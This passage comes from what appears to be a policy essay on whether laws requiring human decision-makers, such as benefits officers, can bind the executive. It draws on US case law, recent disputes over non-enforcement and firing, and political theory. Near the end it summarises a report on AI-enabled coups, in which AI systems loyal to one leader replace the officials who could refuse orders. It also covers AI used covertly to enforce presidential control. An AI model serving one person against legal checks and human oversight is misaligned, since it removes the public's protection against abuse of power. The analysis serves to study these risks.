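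As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have pre-empted the state laws. California enacted SB 947 in September and Colorado adopted its rules in November. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan treated the January start dates in both states as settled.

The order may still have had an effect, since Colorado repealed its 2024 law five months after Trump singled it out. But Polis had voiced doubts when he signed that law, and businesses had lobbied against it ever since, so the legislature might well have replaced it anyway. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) attributes the change to both local and national pressure. Trump's main complaint in the order was about the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado dropped that duty but kept human review, which wasn't criticized in the order.

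State laws that require humans to make state government decisions are fairly safe from this campaign. The order asks for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws, but not state rules on how state governments themselves procure and use AI. Even if Congress enacted the law as requested, a state could still require its own benefits officers to decide cases. However, Congress could attach conditions to the federal money that pays for programs such as SNAP.

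### Lifespans and routes

| Rule | Time in force before the change | Route | Human role that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 limit on solely automated administrative decisions | About 40 years | Government bill passed by Parliament in 2018; the Constitutional Council upheld it with a limit on self-revising algorithms | A person must take part in deciding appeals; the agency must control and explain the algorithm |
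| Brazil, 2018 right to review by a natural person | None | Provisional measure in 2018, then a veto in 2019 that Congress let stand | None required; a machine may carry out the review |
| United Kingdom, Article 22 | 7 years and 8 months | Government bill passed by Parliament in 2025 | Human intervention on request; stricter limits for sensitive data |
| Colorado, 2024 AI law | None | Postponement in 2025, replacement by statute in 2026 | Review on request where commercially reasonable, from January 2027 |
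| California, SB 947 | Not yet in force | Enacted in 2026 after the governor vetoed an earlier bill | A person must corroborate dismissals and discipline that rest mainly on software, from July 2027 |

An average lifespan calculated from this table would be misleading, because the table contains four rules that were changed and one that is two months old. A search for interesting cases will miss a rule that a legislature adopts and then leaves alone for thirty years, because it rarely makes the news. Most European Union member states, for example, have applied Article 22 since 2018 without any such dispute. The countries also differ in too many ways to attribute the outcome to a single cause.

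The executive can remove a human-decision requirement even when it is set by statute. In Brazil, one president deleted the human reviewer by decree and the next blocked its return. A court can also add a limit while approving a repeal, as happened in France. The British and French changes both began as government bills, so putting the requirement in a statute delayed its change by some years and led to a public debate, but gave nobody independent of the government a veto.

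The two rules that changed before they took effect, in Brazil and Colorado, were removed within about two years of adoption. That matches what happened to the oversight duties in the EU AI Act, though three cases are little evidence. Colorado's new law and California's SB 947 have not yet taken effect either, so their opponents have until January and July 2027, respectively, to try to get them changed first.

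## Court rulings on whether an executive is bound by decision rules

Even if nobody repeals, postpones or waives a requirement that humans make a decision, it can fail if the executive ignores it and no court intervenes. American courts have rarely ruled on laws that keep machines out of government decisions, but for almost two centuries they have heard cases about officials who disregarded rules on who must decide or declined to do what a statute required.

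### Rules that an executive makes for itself

Joseph Accardi entered the United States from Canada by train in 1932 without a visa, and the government began proceedings to deport him in 1947. A statute let the attorney general suspend the deportation of some people of good character. Regulations delegated that power to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members the attorney general appointed and could dismiss at will. In October 1952, while Accardi's case was on appeal, the attorney general announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi claimed that the board had received a confidential list of a hundred people that included his name. The board ruled against him six months after the announcement.

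In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation alleged that the attorney general had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision to deny him relief. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he should have a chance to prove this, and a new hearing if he succeeded. The attorney general's regulations had given the board discretion over such cases. The attorney general could take back that power by changing the regulations, but while they stood, he could not dictate the board's decisions, because an official who has discretion must use it "according to his own understanding and conscience". Lawyers now call the broader rule, that an agency must follow its own binding regulations, the Accardi principle.

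Those words come close to a general requirement that a human decide, although the justices were not thinking of machines. Suppose a federal regulation gives the district benefits officer discretion over whether to end a family's benefits, and the department head then tells officers to accept whatever the software recommends. The family could argue that the department head was dictating the officer's decision through the software, much as the attorney general had allegedly done through a list.

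The four dissenters thought the board was only the attorney general's staff and its opinion only advice. They compared the power to suspend a deportation to the power to pardon, which courts don't supervise. But the regulations already let the attorney general take over any case and decide it himself. The majority's demand seems modest, because it left him that power and only required him to use it openly.

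In 1973, during the Watergate scandal, the attorney general issued a regulation that allowed the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, to be fired only for "extraordinary improprieties". When Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order to hand over President Nixon's tape recordings, Nixon ordered his dismissal. The attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order, and Nixon dismissed the deputy attorney general for refusing. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox on 20 October. Three days later Bork revoked the regulation, and within three weeks he issued a nearly identical one for a new prosecutor.

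In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found Bork's dismissal of Cox illegal. The regulation in force that day had the force of law and allowed Cox's removal only for extraordinary impropriety, which the government admitted he had not committed. Judge Gerhard Gesell also held that revoking the regulation later did not make the dismissal legal, because an agency may not revoke a regulation arbitrarily and Bork had revoked this one only as "a ruse" to remove Cox. By the same reasoning, a department could not suspend a regulation requiring human decisions for a month, let software clear a backlog of terminations, and then restore the rule.

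Gesell declared Cox's firing illegal but ordered no remedy, because Cox had not joined the lawsuit and was returning to Harvard. He dismissed the consumer advocate Ralph Nader from the case for lack of standing, the personal stake needed to sue. He let three members of Congress continue, but a court today would probably dismiss them too, because the Supreme Court sharply limited suits by legislators in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). The decision also no longer has legal force, because the judgment was vacated in 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Special Counsel Investigations*.

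The new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, subpoenaed more tapes for a criminal trial. Nixon's lawyers argued that courts could not settle a dispute between a president and his subordinate. In *U.S. v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the regulation gave the prosecutor explicit power to contest the president's claims of privilege. The attorney general could in theory revoke the regulation, but until he did, "the Executive Branch is bound by it". Nixon lost the case and resigned sixteen days later.

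The administration could have tried to revoke the regulation at any time before the ruling. Politics probably prevented it, since the dismissal of Cox had already led members of Congress to call for impeachment. The new regulation also allowed Jaworski's removal only if eight congressional leaders were consulted and their consensus supported it. That clause could also be revoked, but it ensured that Congress would notice.

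The Justice Department's current rules on special counsels date from 1999 and are easier to remove. The department adopted them without public comment, so the Congressional Research Service concludes that the department could probably repeal them immediately. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the rules partly because they were so easy to repeal. A witness had argued that Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, was too independent to hold office without Senate confirmation. The court answered that the attorney general could rescind the rules at any time, so Mueller "effectively serves at the pleasure" of a superior. Rules that protected him more might have made his appointment unconstitutional.

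Many directives now include a clause meant to prevent people from enforcing them in court. The special counsel rules end with a section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *No creation of rights*, under which nobody can rely on the rules to create an enforceable right. NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, ends with a similar clause, under which the memorandum does not "create any right or benefit" enforceable against the government or its officials. The Watergate regulation, by contrast, expressly authorized the prosecutor to contest the president's privilege claims.

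Officials who receive a directive must follow it even if it carries a disclaimer. A commander who ignores NSPM-11's requirement for controllable AI can be disciplined, but the superior who would impose the discipline may be the person who wants the rule ignored. Even without a disclaimer, courts have generally refused to let outsiders enforce internal guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Accardi principle is therefore of little use to people affected by memoranda such as M-25-21. An agency that wanted its rule to bind it in court would adopt it as a regulation after public comment and leave out the disclaimer, but few agencies have a reason to do that voluntarily.

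### Statutes that an executive declines to carry out

England settled part of this question in 1689. James II had suspended laws that penalized Catholics and Protestant dissenters and had excused individuals from other laws, practices now called non-enforcement and waiver. After he fled, Parliament's Bill of Rights declared that the "pretended power of suspending of laws" without Parliament's consent was illegal. It also condemned the power of dispensing with laws in particular cases, "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late". The US Constitution has no matching prohibition but requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

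In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the president's duty to execute the laws implies a power to forbid their execution, calling it "entirely inadmissible". Congress had told the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit a firm of mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury lawyer found it was owed. Kendall thought the award too high and credited only part of it. The Court held that a judge could order him to credit the rest, because the statute left him nothing to decide.

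*Kendall* protects people best when a statute imposes a definite duty. A law that tells a department to use "appropriate" human judgment leaves it so much discretion that a judge would hesitate to order any particular action. The invented statute is much closer to *Kendall* because it forbids stopping a payment until the officer has decided. Until she does, the department has no discretion and must keep paying. Drafters could copy this structure, in which a family keeps what it has until a person decides otherwise.

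In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it hadn't approved for executions, and the agency declined. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend limited staff and money, and that it doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency standards for enforcement. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's statutory responsibilities.

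A family's ability to challenge a violation therefore depends partly on whom the human-decision requirement binds. If a federal department uses software to stop a family's payment, the family can sue because the department has acted against it. If a state office does so and the USDA fails to enforce the merit-staff rule, a suit to make the USDA act will probably fail under *Heckler*. The family may still be able to sue the state, but only if the statute gives the family a right that courts will enforce.

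In 2025 the executive openly declined to enforce a statute on TikTok. Congress had passed the law in 2024 by large majorities, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. It barred companies from distributing or hosting the app unless TikTok's Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect on 19 January, and the next day President Trump ordered a 75-day suspension of enforcement. According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, the order also covered the hours before he signed it. He then extended the suspension repeatedly.

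Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* explains that the statute let the president delay the ban once, for 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way. No sale was under way, so the certification would have been false. He relied instead on promises from the Justice Department.

According to Lawfare, the department sent letters to ten companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The letters stated that the companies had broken no law during the suspension, and many added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them. In a letter to Google, Attorney General Pamela Bondi (2025) based this position on Article II of the Constitution, which defines the president's powers. She wrote that the president had determined that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties. The journalist Charlie Savage reported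 that the letters portrayed Trump as having nullified the statute's legal effects.

That goes well beyond the discretion *Heckler* protects. An agency that pursues the worst offenders first because it lacks the resources to pursue them all still accepts that the law applies to everyone, whereas Bondi argued that the law had to give way. A president could make the same argument about a statute that requires human approval for military or intelligence decisions, since approval takes time and the delay could be said to interfere with national security. The argument would be harder to make about a statute requiring human approval for food aid decisions.

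Someone still has to bring the question to court. In the TikTok case, the companies that received the letters had no wish to sue. Lawfare considers two other possible plaintiffs: a rival app developer that is losing market share and a group of users worried that China is collecting their data. It expects both to have great difficulty. Courts are likely to find the harm from surveillance too speculative, and a rival with provable losses might still be blocked by *Heckler*.

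Those companies did take a risk. Lawfare argues that a later administration would probably not have to honor the promises, and the potential penalties approach a trillion dollars. The statute stayed in force even though it wasn't enforced, so it could still deter a cautious company. Statutes that require human decisions seldom have penalties that large. California's new law on automated dismissals, for example, sets $500 per violation. A supplier of benefits software with a similar letter from the attorney general would have much less to fear from the next president.

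A family that loses its benefits is in a better position to sue than TikTok's users, because it can show exactly how much money it lost. Most requirements about individual decisions create a plaintiff like this whenever an agency breaks them, provided that the person finds out. Rules on weapons and secret surveillance usually don't, because people under surveillance rarely know about it and American courts have been very reluctant to hear claims from people harmed by military strikes abroad. Private lawsuits are therefore least likely to enforce the human-judgment rules with the highest stakes.

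### A statute that contains its own exception

An executive doesn't need to claim a power to ignore a statute if it can invoke an exception in the statute itself. Federal law gives most civil servants the right to bargain collectively through a union. The same law lets the president exclude an agency if national security, intelligence, counterintelligence or "investigative" work is "a primary function" of that agency and the president determines that the bargaining rules can't be applied there consistently with national security. President Carter first used the exception in 1979, and later presidents excluded more offices.

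On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14251, which excluded about forty agencies and parts of agencies from the federal labor-management relations statute. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026) notes that some, such as the federal cybersecurity agency, resembled earlier exclusions, while others included the Food and Drug Administration and the Bureau of Land Management. The order also covered the whole Treasury except the bureau that prints banknotes, and it didn't explain how each office did security work. A second order in August added the National Weather Service, among others.

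Unions sued, but they had to overcome an unfavorable precedent. In *AFGE v. Reagan*, a federal appeals court in Washington had upheld a similar order covering parts of the US Marshals Service. The court applied the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The unions in 2025 had more evidence against this presumption. Several judges read a White House fact sheet issued with the order as a sign that the president was retaliating against unions that opposed him, and guidance from the personnel office linked the exclusions to unrelated workforce goals.

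In all five cases, the trial court blocked the order at least in part. The appeals courts were more divided.

| Case | What the trial judge did | Position on 10 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NTEU v. Trump | Blocked the order, finding clear evidence of improper purposes | Appeals court suspended the injunction; appeal undecided |
| AFSA v. Trump, on the foreign service | Blocked the order on similar grounds | Appeals court suspended the injunction; appeal undecided |
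| FEA v. Trump, on schools for military families | Blocked the order | Injunction in force; appeal undecided |
| AFL-CIO v. Trump | Blocked the order, finding that the president had exceeded the exception | Injunction in force; appeal on hold |
| AFGE v. Trump, in California | Blocked the order as probable retaliation | Appeals court cancelled the injunction |

None of these rulings finally decided whether the order is lawful. The appeals judges who sided with the government mostly stressed how little they could review. In the foreign service case, they called the proper standard "exceedingly deferential" because the statute left the judgment to the president and the subject was national security. In the California case, they concluded that the president would have signed the order regardless of what the unions had said about him. Anthropic's retaliation claim initially fared better a month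 later, when a judge blocked the government's measures against the company, but that case involved no exception for the president's judgment.

Timing also worked against the unions. In May 2025 the Washington appeals court suspended the first injunction, partly because the government had told agencies not to end union contracts until the litigation was over. The California panel relied on the same instruction. In February 2026 the personnel office told agencies to go ahead, though the main appeals were undecided, and the Internal Revenue Service ended its contract with the Treasury employees' union that month. Meanwhile, the Washington appeals court had asked whether the unions should have taken their claims to the federal labor board, although the order had removed them from the law that the board enforces.

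A similar exception could make a human-decision statute ineffective. Suppose Congress requires an officer to decide every termination of benefits but lets the president exempt any office with "investigative" work as a primary function. The president could exempt a welfare department's fraud unit because it investigates people, and the department could then send doubtful cases there for software to decide. The word "a" would widen the exception, because an office can have several primary functions. It has the opposite effect in M-25-21, where the phrase "a principal basis" brings more AI uses under the safeguards.

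Congress can write a narrower exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court once read "national security" in another employment statute to cover only activities directly concerned with protecting the country from subversion or foreign aggression. Putting that definition in the text would exclude the weather service and almost any benefits office. Naming the exempt offices in the statute would also help, as would requiring written findings, reviewable by a judge, for each one. A president could still stretch the definition, but a court could check the exemption against it.

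The order also matters for human-decision rules because the benefits officers' union is one of the groups most likely to defend them. An executive that wants fewer human decisions might start by weakening the union under a different statute that has no provisions on software.

### Whether a person really decided

Suppose the family gets to trial despite these obstacles. The department produces the officer's signature, and the family argues that she only signed what the software had already decided. American courts dealt with the same problem long before software existed, because senior officials have always signed work that others prepared.

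In the 1930s the secretary of agriculture set maximum fees for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing, but the firms alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on conversations with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear." The secretary didn't have to sit through the testimony. Assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider it himself before he decided.

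That principle applies fairly well to an official who signs a machine's output. Software can replace the assistants who sift and summarize evidence, but if a statute assigns the decision to an officer, she must still weigh the findings. An officer who approves a list of 400 names without opening a file has not heard anyone in the sense *Morgan* required.

The same dispute returned to the Court several times, and *United States v. Morgan* (1941) made the principle hard to enforce. The firms' lawyers had questioned the secretary at length about how he reached his decision, including how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with subordinates. The Court said he should never have had to answer, because judges don't have to testify about how they reach their judgments and it thought administrators deserved the same respect. Later cases allow such questions only in unusual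 circumstances, such as strong evidence of bad faith.

The law requires the official to consider the evidence but usually prevents anyone from asking her whether she did. The second rule is sensible because officials who make thousands of decisions could otherwise spend much of their time explaining them in court, and many would give an answer that matched the file. But without such testimony, a court will normally apply the presumption of regularity and assume that whoever signed a decision made it.

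In Accardi's own case, a court did ask whether the board had decided freely. At the hearing he had won the right to, the board's five members testified that they had. Only one said he had known that Accardi was a target of the attorney general's program, and another said he might have known. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the Supreme Court ruled against Accardi. The majority accepted the members' testimony and refused to speculate about "subconscious psychological pressures".

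Justice Hugo Black dissented, and his approach would work better for automated decisions. Citing the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, he called it bad practice to question the board members about their thoughts, and he looked instead at the conditions in which they worked. The attorney general could fire them at will, and the department had widely publicized its deportation program and demanded daily progress reports on it. Black thought nobody in that position could judge Accardi's case impartially, even if they sincerely believed they could. The studies of people who defer to automated advice strengthen his argument, because an officer may honestly say that the software didn't influence her and be wrong.

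Working conditions are also easier to prove than thoughts, because the department's computers may record when the officer opened a file, which documents she looked at, how long she spent and how often she rejected the recommendation. A court can read those records without asking what she was thinking. Colorado's new rules rely on much the same evidence and require the company to prove that its human was independent. In most federal cases, the family would have the burden of proof and would first have to persuade a judge to order the department to hand over the records.

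Courts have so far been reluctant to infer much from how quickly an official decides cases. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an appeals court in Boston considered a member of the same immigration board who had decided more than 50 appeals in one day, about one every ten minutes. The court would not conclude from this pace that the member had skipped the required review, though it said that evidence of systematic violations would be a different matter. The case against an officer with 72 seconds per file, day after day, would be much stronger, but the department could reply that most files are simple and that she spent her time on the hard ones.

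Some judges have asked for the reasons behind a decision, which let them avoid ruling on whether a person was involved in it. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The court found a probable violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because the contractor had given no "ascertainable standards" and no "individualized rationale" for the cut.

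That ruling gives people a valuable right to an explanation, but not a right to a human decision. It also made it harder to use older software that produced only a number. A current language model could write a clear, specific and plausible explanation for each of the 400 terminations in a few minutes, and the officer could sign them all. A judge who read only those letters might find them better reasoned than the ones officials used to write. The judge would need the log to learn whether a person had made the decisions. A statute that requires a human decision should therefore also require the department to keep a log and disclose it to the family on request.

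## Theories of whether law can constrain the executive it is meant to check

A court order against a welfare department works only if the department obeys it, and the marshals and officials who would enforce the order also work for the executive. Political theorists have debated since the eighteenth century why a government with soldiers, money and a large staff would obey legal limits on its power.

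### Parchment barriers

In *Federalist* No. 48 (1788), James Madison argued that writing each branch's limits into a constitution was not enough, because several American states had done so and their legislatures had crossed these "parchment barriers" anyway. His remedy, in No. 51, was to make ambition "counteract ambition" by giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others.

Posner and Vermeule, who had defended legislative entrenchment in 2002, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legal checks on the executive have failed. In a crisis, Congress acts too slowly and hands over broad powers, and judges, who know less than the executive about the danger, mostly defer. The laws Congress passed in the 1970s to restrain presidents, such as the War Powers Resolution, have done little. Posner and Vermeule think politics still restrains presidents. A president who wants cooperation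 has to persuade people of his good faith, and may accept limits on himself to do so, such as by appointing members of the other party.

Their theory explains some of the American record well. Trump's budget office kept most of the oversight duties for government AI after he revoked Biden's order, although no statute required a human reviewer. If presidents accept such duties to win trust, the duties will last as long as presidents think the trust is worth the trouble. And when the administration declined to enforce the TikTok law, the large majorities in Congress that had passed it did nothing effective in response.

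Richard Pildes replied in *Law and the President* (2012) that Posner and Vermeule separate law from politics too sharply. People judge a president partly by whether he seems to be acting lawfully, so breaking the law hurts him politically. If presidents need credibility as badly as Posner and Vermeule believe, obeying the law is one of the best ways to get it, so even a president who cared only about consequences would often comply.

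Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison, in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint* (2013), describe how law can constrain a president from inside the government. Many officials, especially lawyers, believe they should follow the law, and others fear the consequences of breaking it. The habit of giving legal reasons also limits what a president can do, even when the reasons are insincere, because not every action has a plausible legal justification. They caution that obedience alone is weak evidence of constraint, since a president may obey a law that requires only what he wanted to do anyway.

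The replies seem right about presidents in general, but they give less reason to expect human-decision requirements to hold. Pildes's reply depends on the public finding out about a violation and caring about it. Bradley and Morrison's depends on officials who can object, and a human-decision requirement is itself what keeps some of those officials in government.

### Resistance as a coordination problem

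Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains how a written rule can restrain a ruler who controls the police. The ruler needs some support to stay in power. If enough groups withdraw their support together, he has to back down, but a group that resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing.

Suppose a welfare department begins cutting off payments without an officer's decision, which harms both the claimants' association and the officers' union. Say, with invented numbers, that each group loses 1 by challenging the department. If both challenge, the department backs down and each group saves something worth 3. If only one does, the department carries on. Each cell lists the association's result first.

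| | Union challenges | Union stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Association challenges** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Association stays quiet** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The outcome is stable if both groups challenge or both stay quiet, because neither group then gains by changing its choice alone. The association's choice therefore depends on whether it expects the union to join. If it thinks the union will join with probability *p*, challenging is worth 3*p* − 1 on average, so it should challenge only if *p* is above one third.

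A clear rule can raise *p* without adding any force of its own. When everyone knows that only an officer may stop a payment, each group can see a violation and assume that the other does too. Under a vague rule, the association may be sure the department has gone too far but doubt that the union agrees.

Weingast's ruler usually uses a cleverer strategy and harms only one group. The other group then loses by resisting and gains nothing at the time, so it will help the first group only if it expects help when the ruler turns on it. His main historical case is England, where many Tories tolerated the Stuart kings' treatment of the Whigs until James II turned on the Tories too. The settlement of 1689 then listed royal acts that both parties had agreed to resist.

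Most people never deal with a benefits office, so this second version fits the officer's rule better. The association would need allies whose own payments are safe, such as taxpayers worried about what the same software might do to their tax returns.

### Can anyone see the violation?

When a president stays in office after his term ends, the whole country can see that he has broken a rule. It is harder to tell when a benefits officer signs decisions without reading them, because the signatures look the same as careful ones. Each family sees only its own letter, so only the department can see the pattern.

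Suppose each group in the model notices the violation with probability *q*, independently of the other, and challenges if it notices. A group that has noticed then expects the other to challenge with probability *q*, so challenging is worthwhile only if *q* is above one third. For an open repeal, *q* is close to 1. If *q* is 0.1 for unread signatures, a group that discovers them will probably keep quiet. Even if *q* is 0.5, both groups notice only a quarter of the time.

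An executive that expects resistance has good reason to keep the law's text unchanged and instead leave it unenforced or weaken it in practice. But changing the law publicly does not always provoke resistance. The European Union postponed its oversight duties in public, and most governments wanted the delay.

Drafters can make violations of a human-decision requirement easier to see. Two groups are more likely to agree on whether an officer exceeded a limit of forty terminations per day than on whether there was "meaningful human involvement." A statute could also require every termination letter to name the officer who decided. An association that collected a few hundred letters would then notice if one name appeared on most of them, without needing the department's records.

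### How AI changes the executive's dependence on people

All these theories assume that rulers need other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that AI could end that dependence. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Sufficiently capable AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, and strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect.

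In one of their scenarios, a popular president openly announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the deployment goes ahead, and a court allows it under pressure. In April 2025, they thought this required much more capable AI than existed then, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards along the way. They still favor adopting safeguards early, because some need another party's consent to remove, and because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

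*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, describes a less dramatic change that could happen sooner. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president should control everything the executive branch does. In practice, no president could supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay a directive, misread it or never hear of it. But an agency could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts and then run every memo and draft rule through it, in effect applying the president's views even to individual wetlands permits.

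Rozenshtein offers only weak evidence that this has begun. His main example is that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to sort employees' replies to a mass email about resigning. That shows an interest in monitoring staff, which is very different from using AI to decide permits. His claim that the technology permits such control is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on superhuman AI.

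He also doubts that a statute requiring a human in the loop would help. A president can veto it, and a two-thirds majority to override the veto is hard to imagine in a polarized Congress. If it becomes law anyway, the president is responsible for carrying it out and can read it narrowly or ignore it. Where officials do follow it, he warns, human review "could become mere rubber-stamping".

The veto is the weakest of these objections. Presidents sign limits on their own power when a bill also contains something they want, which is how the reporting duties on autonomous weapons became law. California's governor vetoed one bill on automated dismissals and signed a narrower one a year later. Narrow interpretation of the law by the executive is a more serious problem, as Homeland Security's use of the words "principal basis" shows, but legislators can write statutes that leave less to interpret.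 Rubber-stamping is the hardest to prevent, because a department can cause it by giving an officer too many files to review.

Rozenshtein concludes that a slow, divided and argumentative bureaucracy may protect people from tyranny, and he asks supporters of the unitary executive to reconsider their theory. O'Keefe and colleagues, including Rozenshtein, are more cautious and leave open when this friction is essential to liberty. They also note that an AI system could act online without revealing that it belongs to the government. In that case, the groups in Weingast's model wouldn't know whom to resist.

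### The officers and the rule

The benefits officer's rule gives the department a reason to employ officers. The officers are among the few people who would notice if the department broke the rule, and they could refuse to go along. Losing either the rule or the officers would therefore endanger the other.

A hypothetical department with 1,000 officers shows when this arrangement supports itself. The department wants software to make the decisions and officers to sign whatever it produces, but 400 of them would refuse to sign files they hadn't read. If at least 200 officers refuse, work backs up, newspapers notice and the department gives in. If fewer refuse, the department disciplines them and carries on.

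| Situation | Officers | Share who would refuse | Refusals | Refusals needed | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| Some posts cut | 600 | 40% | 240 | 200 | Yes |
| More posts cut | 450 | 40% | 180 | 200 | No |
| Full staff, easier to fire | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 200 | No |
| Full staff, software covers for those who refuse | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 500 | No |

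The threshold is 200 divided by 0.4, or 500 officers. If the department has more than 500, an attempt to bypass them fails, so the department still needs them and their number stays high. If it has fewer, the attempt succeeds, the department needs fewer officers the next year, and resistance weakens further, even though the wording of the statute hasn't changed.

A department can cross the threshold without breaking any law. If it leaves posts unfilled so that its staff shrinks by a tenth each year, 1,000 officers become 531 after six years and 478 after seven. Staff cuts like those the Department of Agriculture has made could have this effect even if nobody intended it.

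The example is too simple because it ignores that officers watch one another. Someone who would refuse alongside 300 colleagues may sign if she expects to be one of only 30 refusing, so the collapse could be more sudden than the table shows. Journalists and courts could counteract this, since one officer who gives them good documents may achieve more than 200 who merely refuse.

Making officers easier to fire changes the result as much as removing more than half of them. A rule that protects officers' jobs may therefore matter as much as the rule that reserves the decision for them.

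### Which human?

A rule that requires a human to decide usually doesn't say which human. A government can therefore comply with the rule while replacing officers whose decisions it dislikes with people who will decide as it wishes. In July 2025 President Trump created Schedule G, a category of federal staff who make or advocate policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Creates New Classification of Federal Employee* (2025), these staff should generally leave with the president who appointed them. The category wouldn't cover a benefits officer, but it might cover the person who writes her instructions.

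The merit-staff rule for food aid is better in this respect, because it specifies how the state must hire the human. The Constitution may limit Congress's power to set similar rules for federal officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the job protection of members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. The statute let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter because her service was inconsistent with his priorities.

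Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president and that subordinates use his power, not their own, so he must be able to remove them. Otherwise, Roberts argued, voters wouldn't know whom to blame. He quoted an earlier case: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal in 1935. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, quotes the dissenters as saying that text, history and precedent all show that Congress may limit the grounds for removal.

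The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5 to 4 for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration hadn't let her answer the charges. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), reads it more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. On either reading, the ruling offers little protection to a benefits office.

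*Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials below the top level, and lower courts have begun to decide. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman ruled on 26 October that the Justice Department had illegally fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whose father, a former FBI director, Trump regards as an enemy. The dismissal email cited only the president's constitutional power and "the laws of the United States". The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 allows such a dismissal only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", with notice and a chance to respond. Furman found that nearly two centuries of precedent let Congress restrict the removal of lower-ranking officers, and he awarded Comey back pay.

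Chuzi (2026) argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that this ruling and a similar one matter to the career workers who received letters like Comey's. He represents fired employees, so he has an interest in reading the rulings broadly. Wagner (2026) reported on 4 December in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that another such lawsuit could proceed.

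A more important case is before the full federal appeals court that hears most civil service disputes. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that it concerns two fired immigration judges. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, calls it perhaps the most important case for federal employees since 1883, though her organization filed briefs supporting the judges. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. Immigration judges, like the board in *Accardi*, decide individual cases under rules that require judgment, so a ruling for the government would make it less likely that such decisions are made by a human who is protected from being fired.

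These cases could leave Congress able to require that a person make a decision but unable to protect that person from being fired for it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. A requirement that a human make a decision is probably such a rule. The Service also suggests quorum rules, under which a board can't act unless enough members are present. A quorum rule is itself a human-decision requirement, and if a president fires too many members, the board can't act until the Senate confirms others.

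### Schedule Policy/Career

Trump has also removed job protection from some career staff by executive order. On 3 June 2026 he placed about 8,000 of them in Schedule Policy/Career, a category for posts that influence policy. The category began in 2020 as Schedule F. Biden revoked it in 2021 and Trump revived it in January 2025, according to Ballotpedia, so the rules on who can fire these officials have changed with each president.

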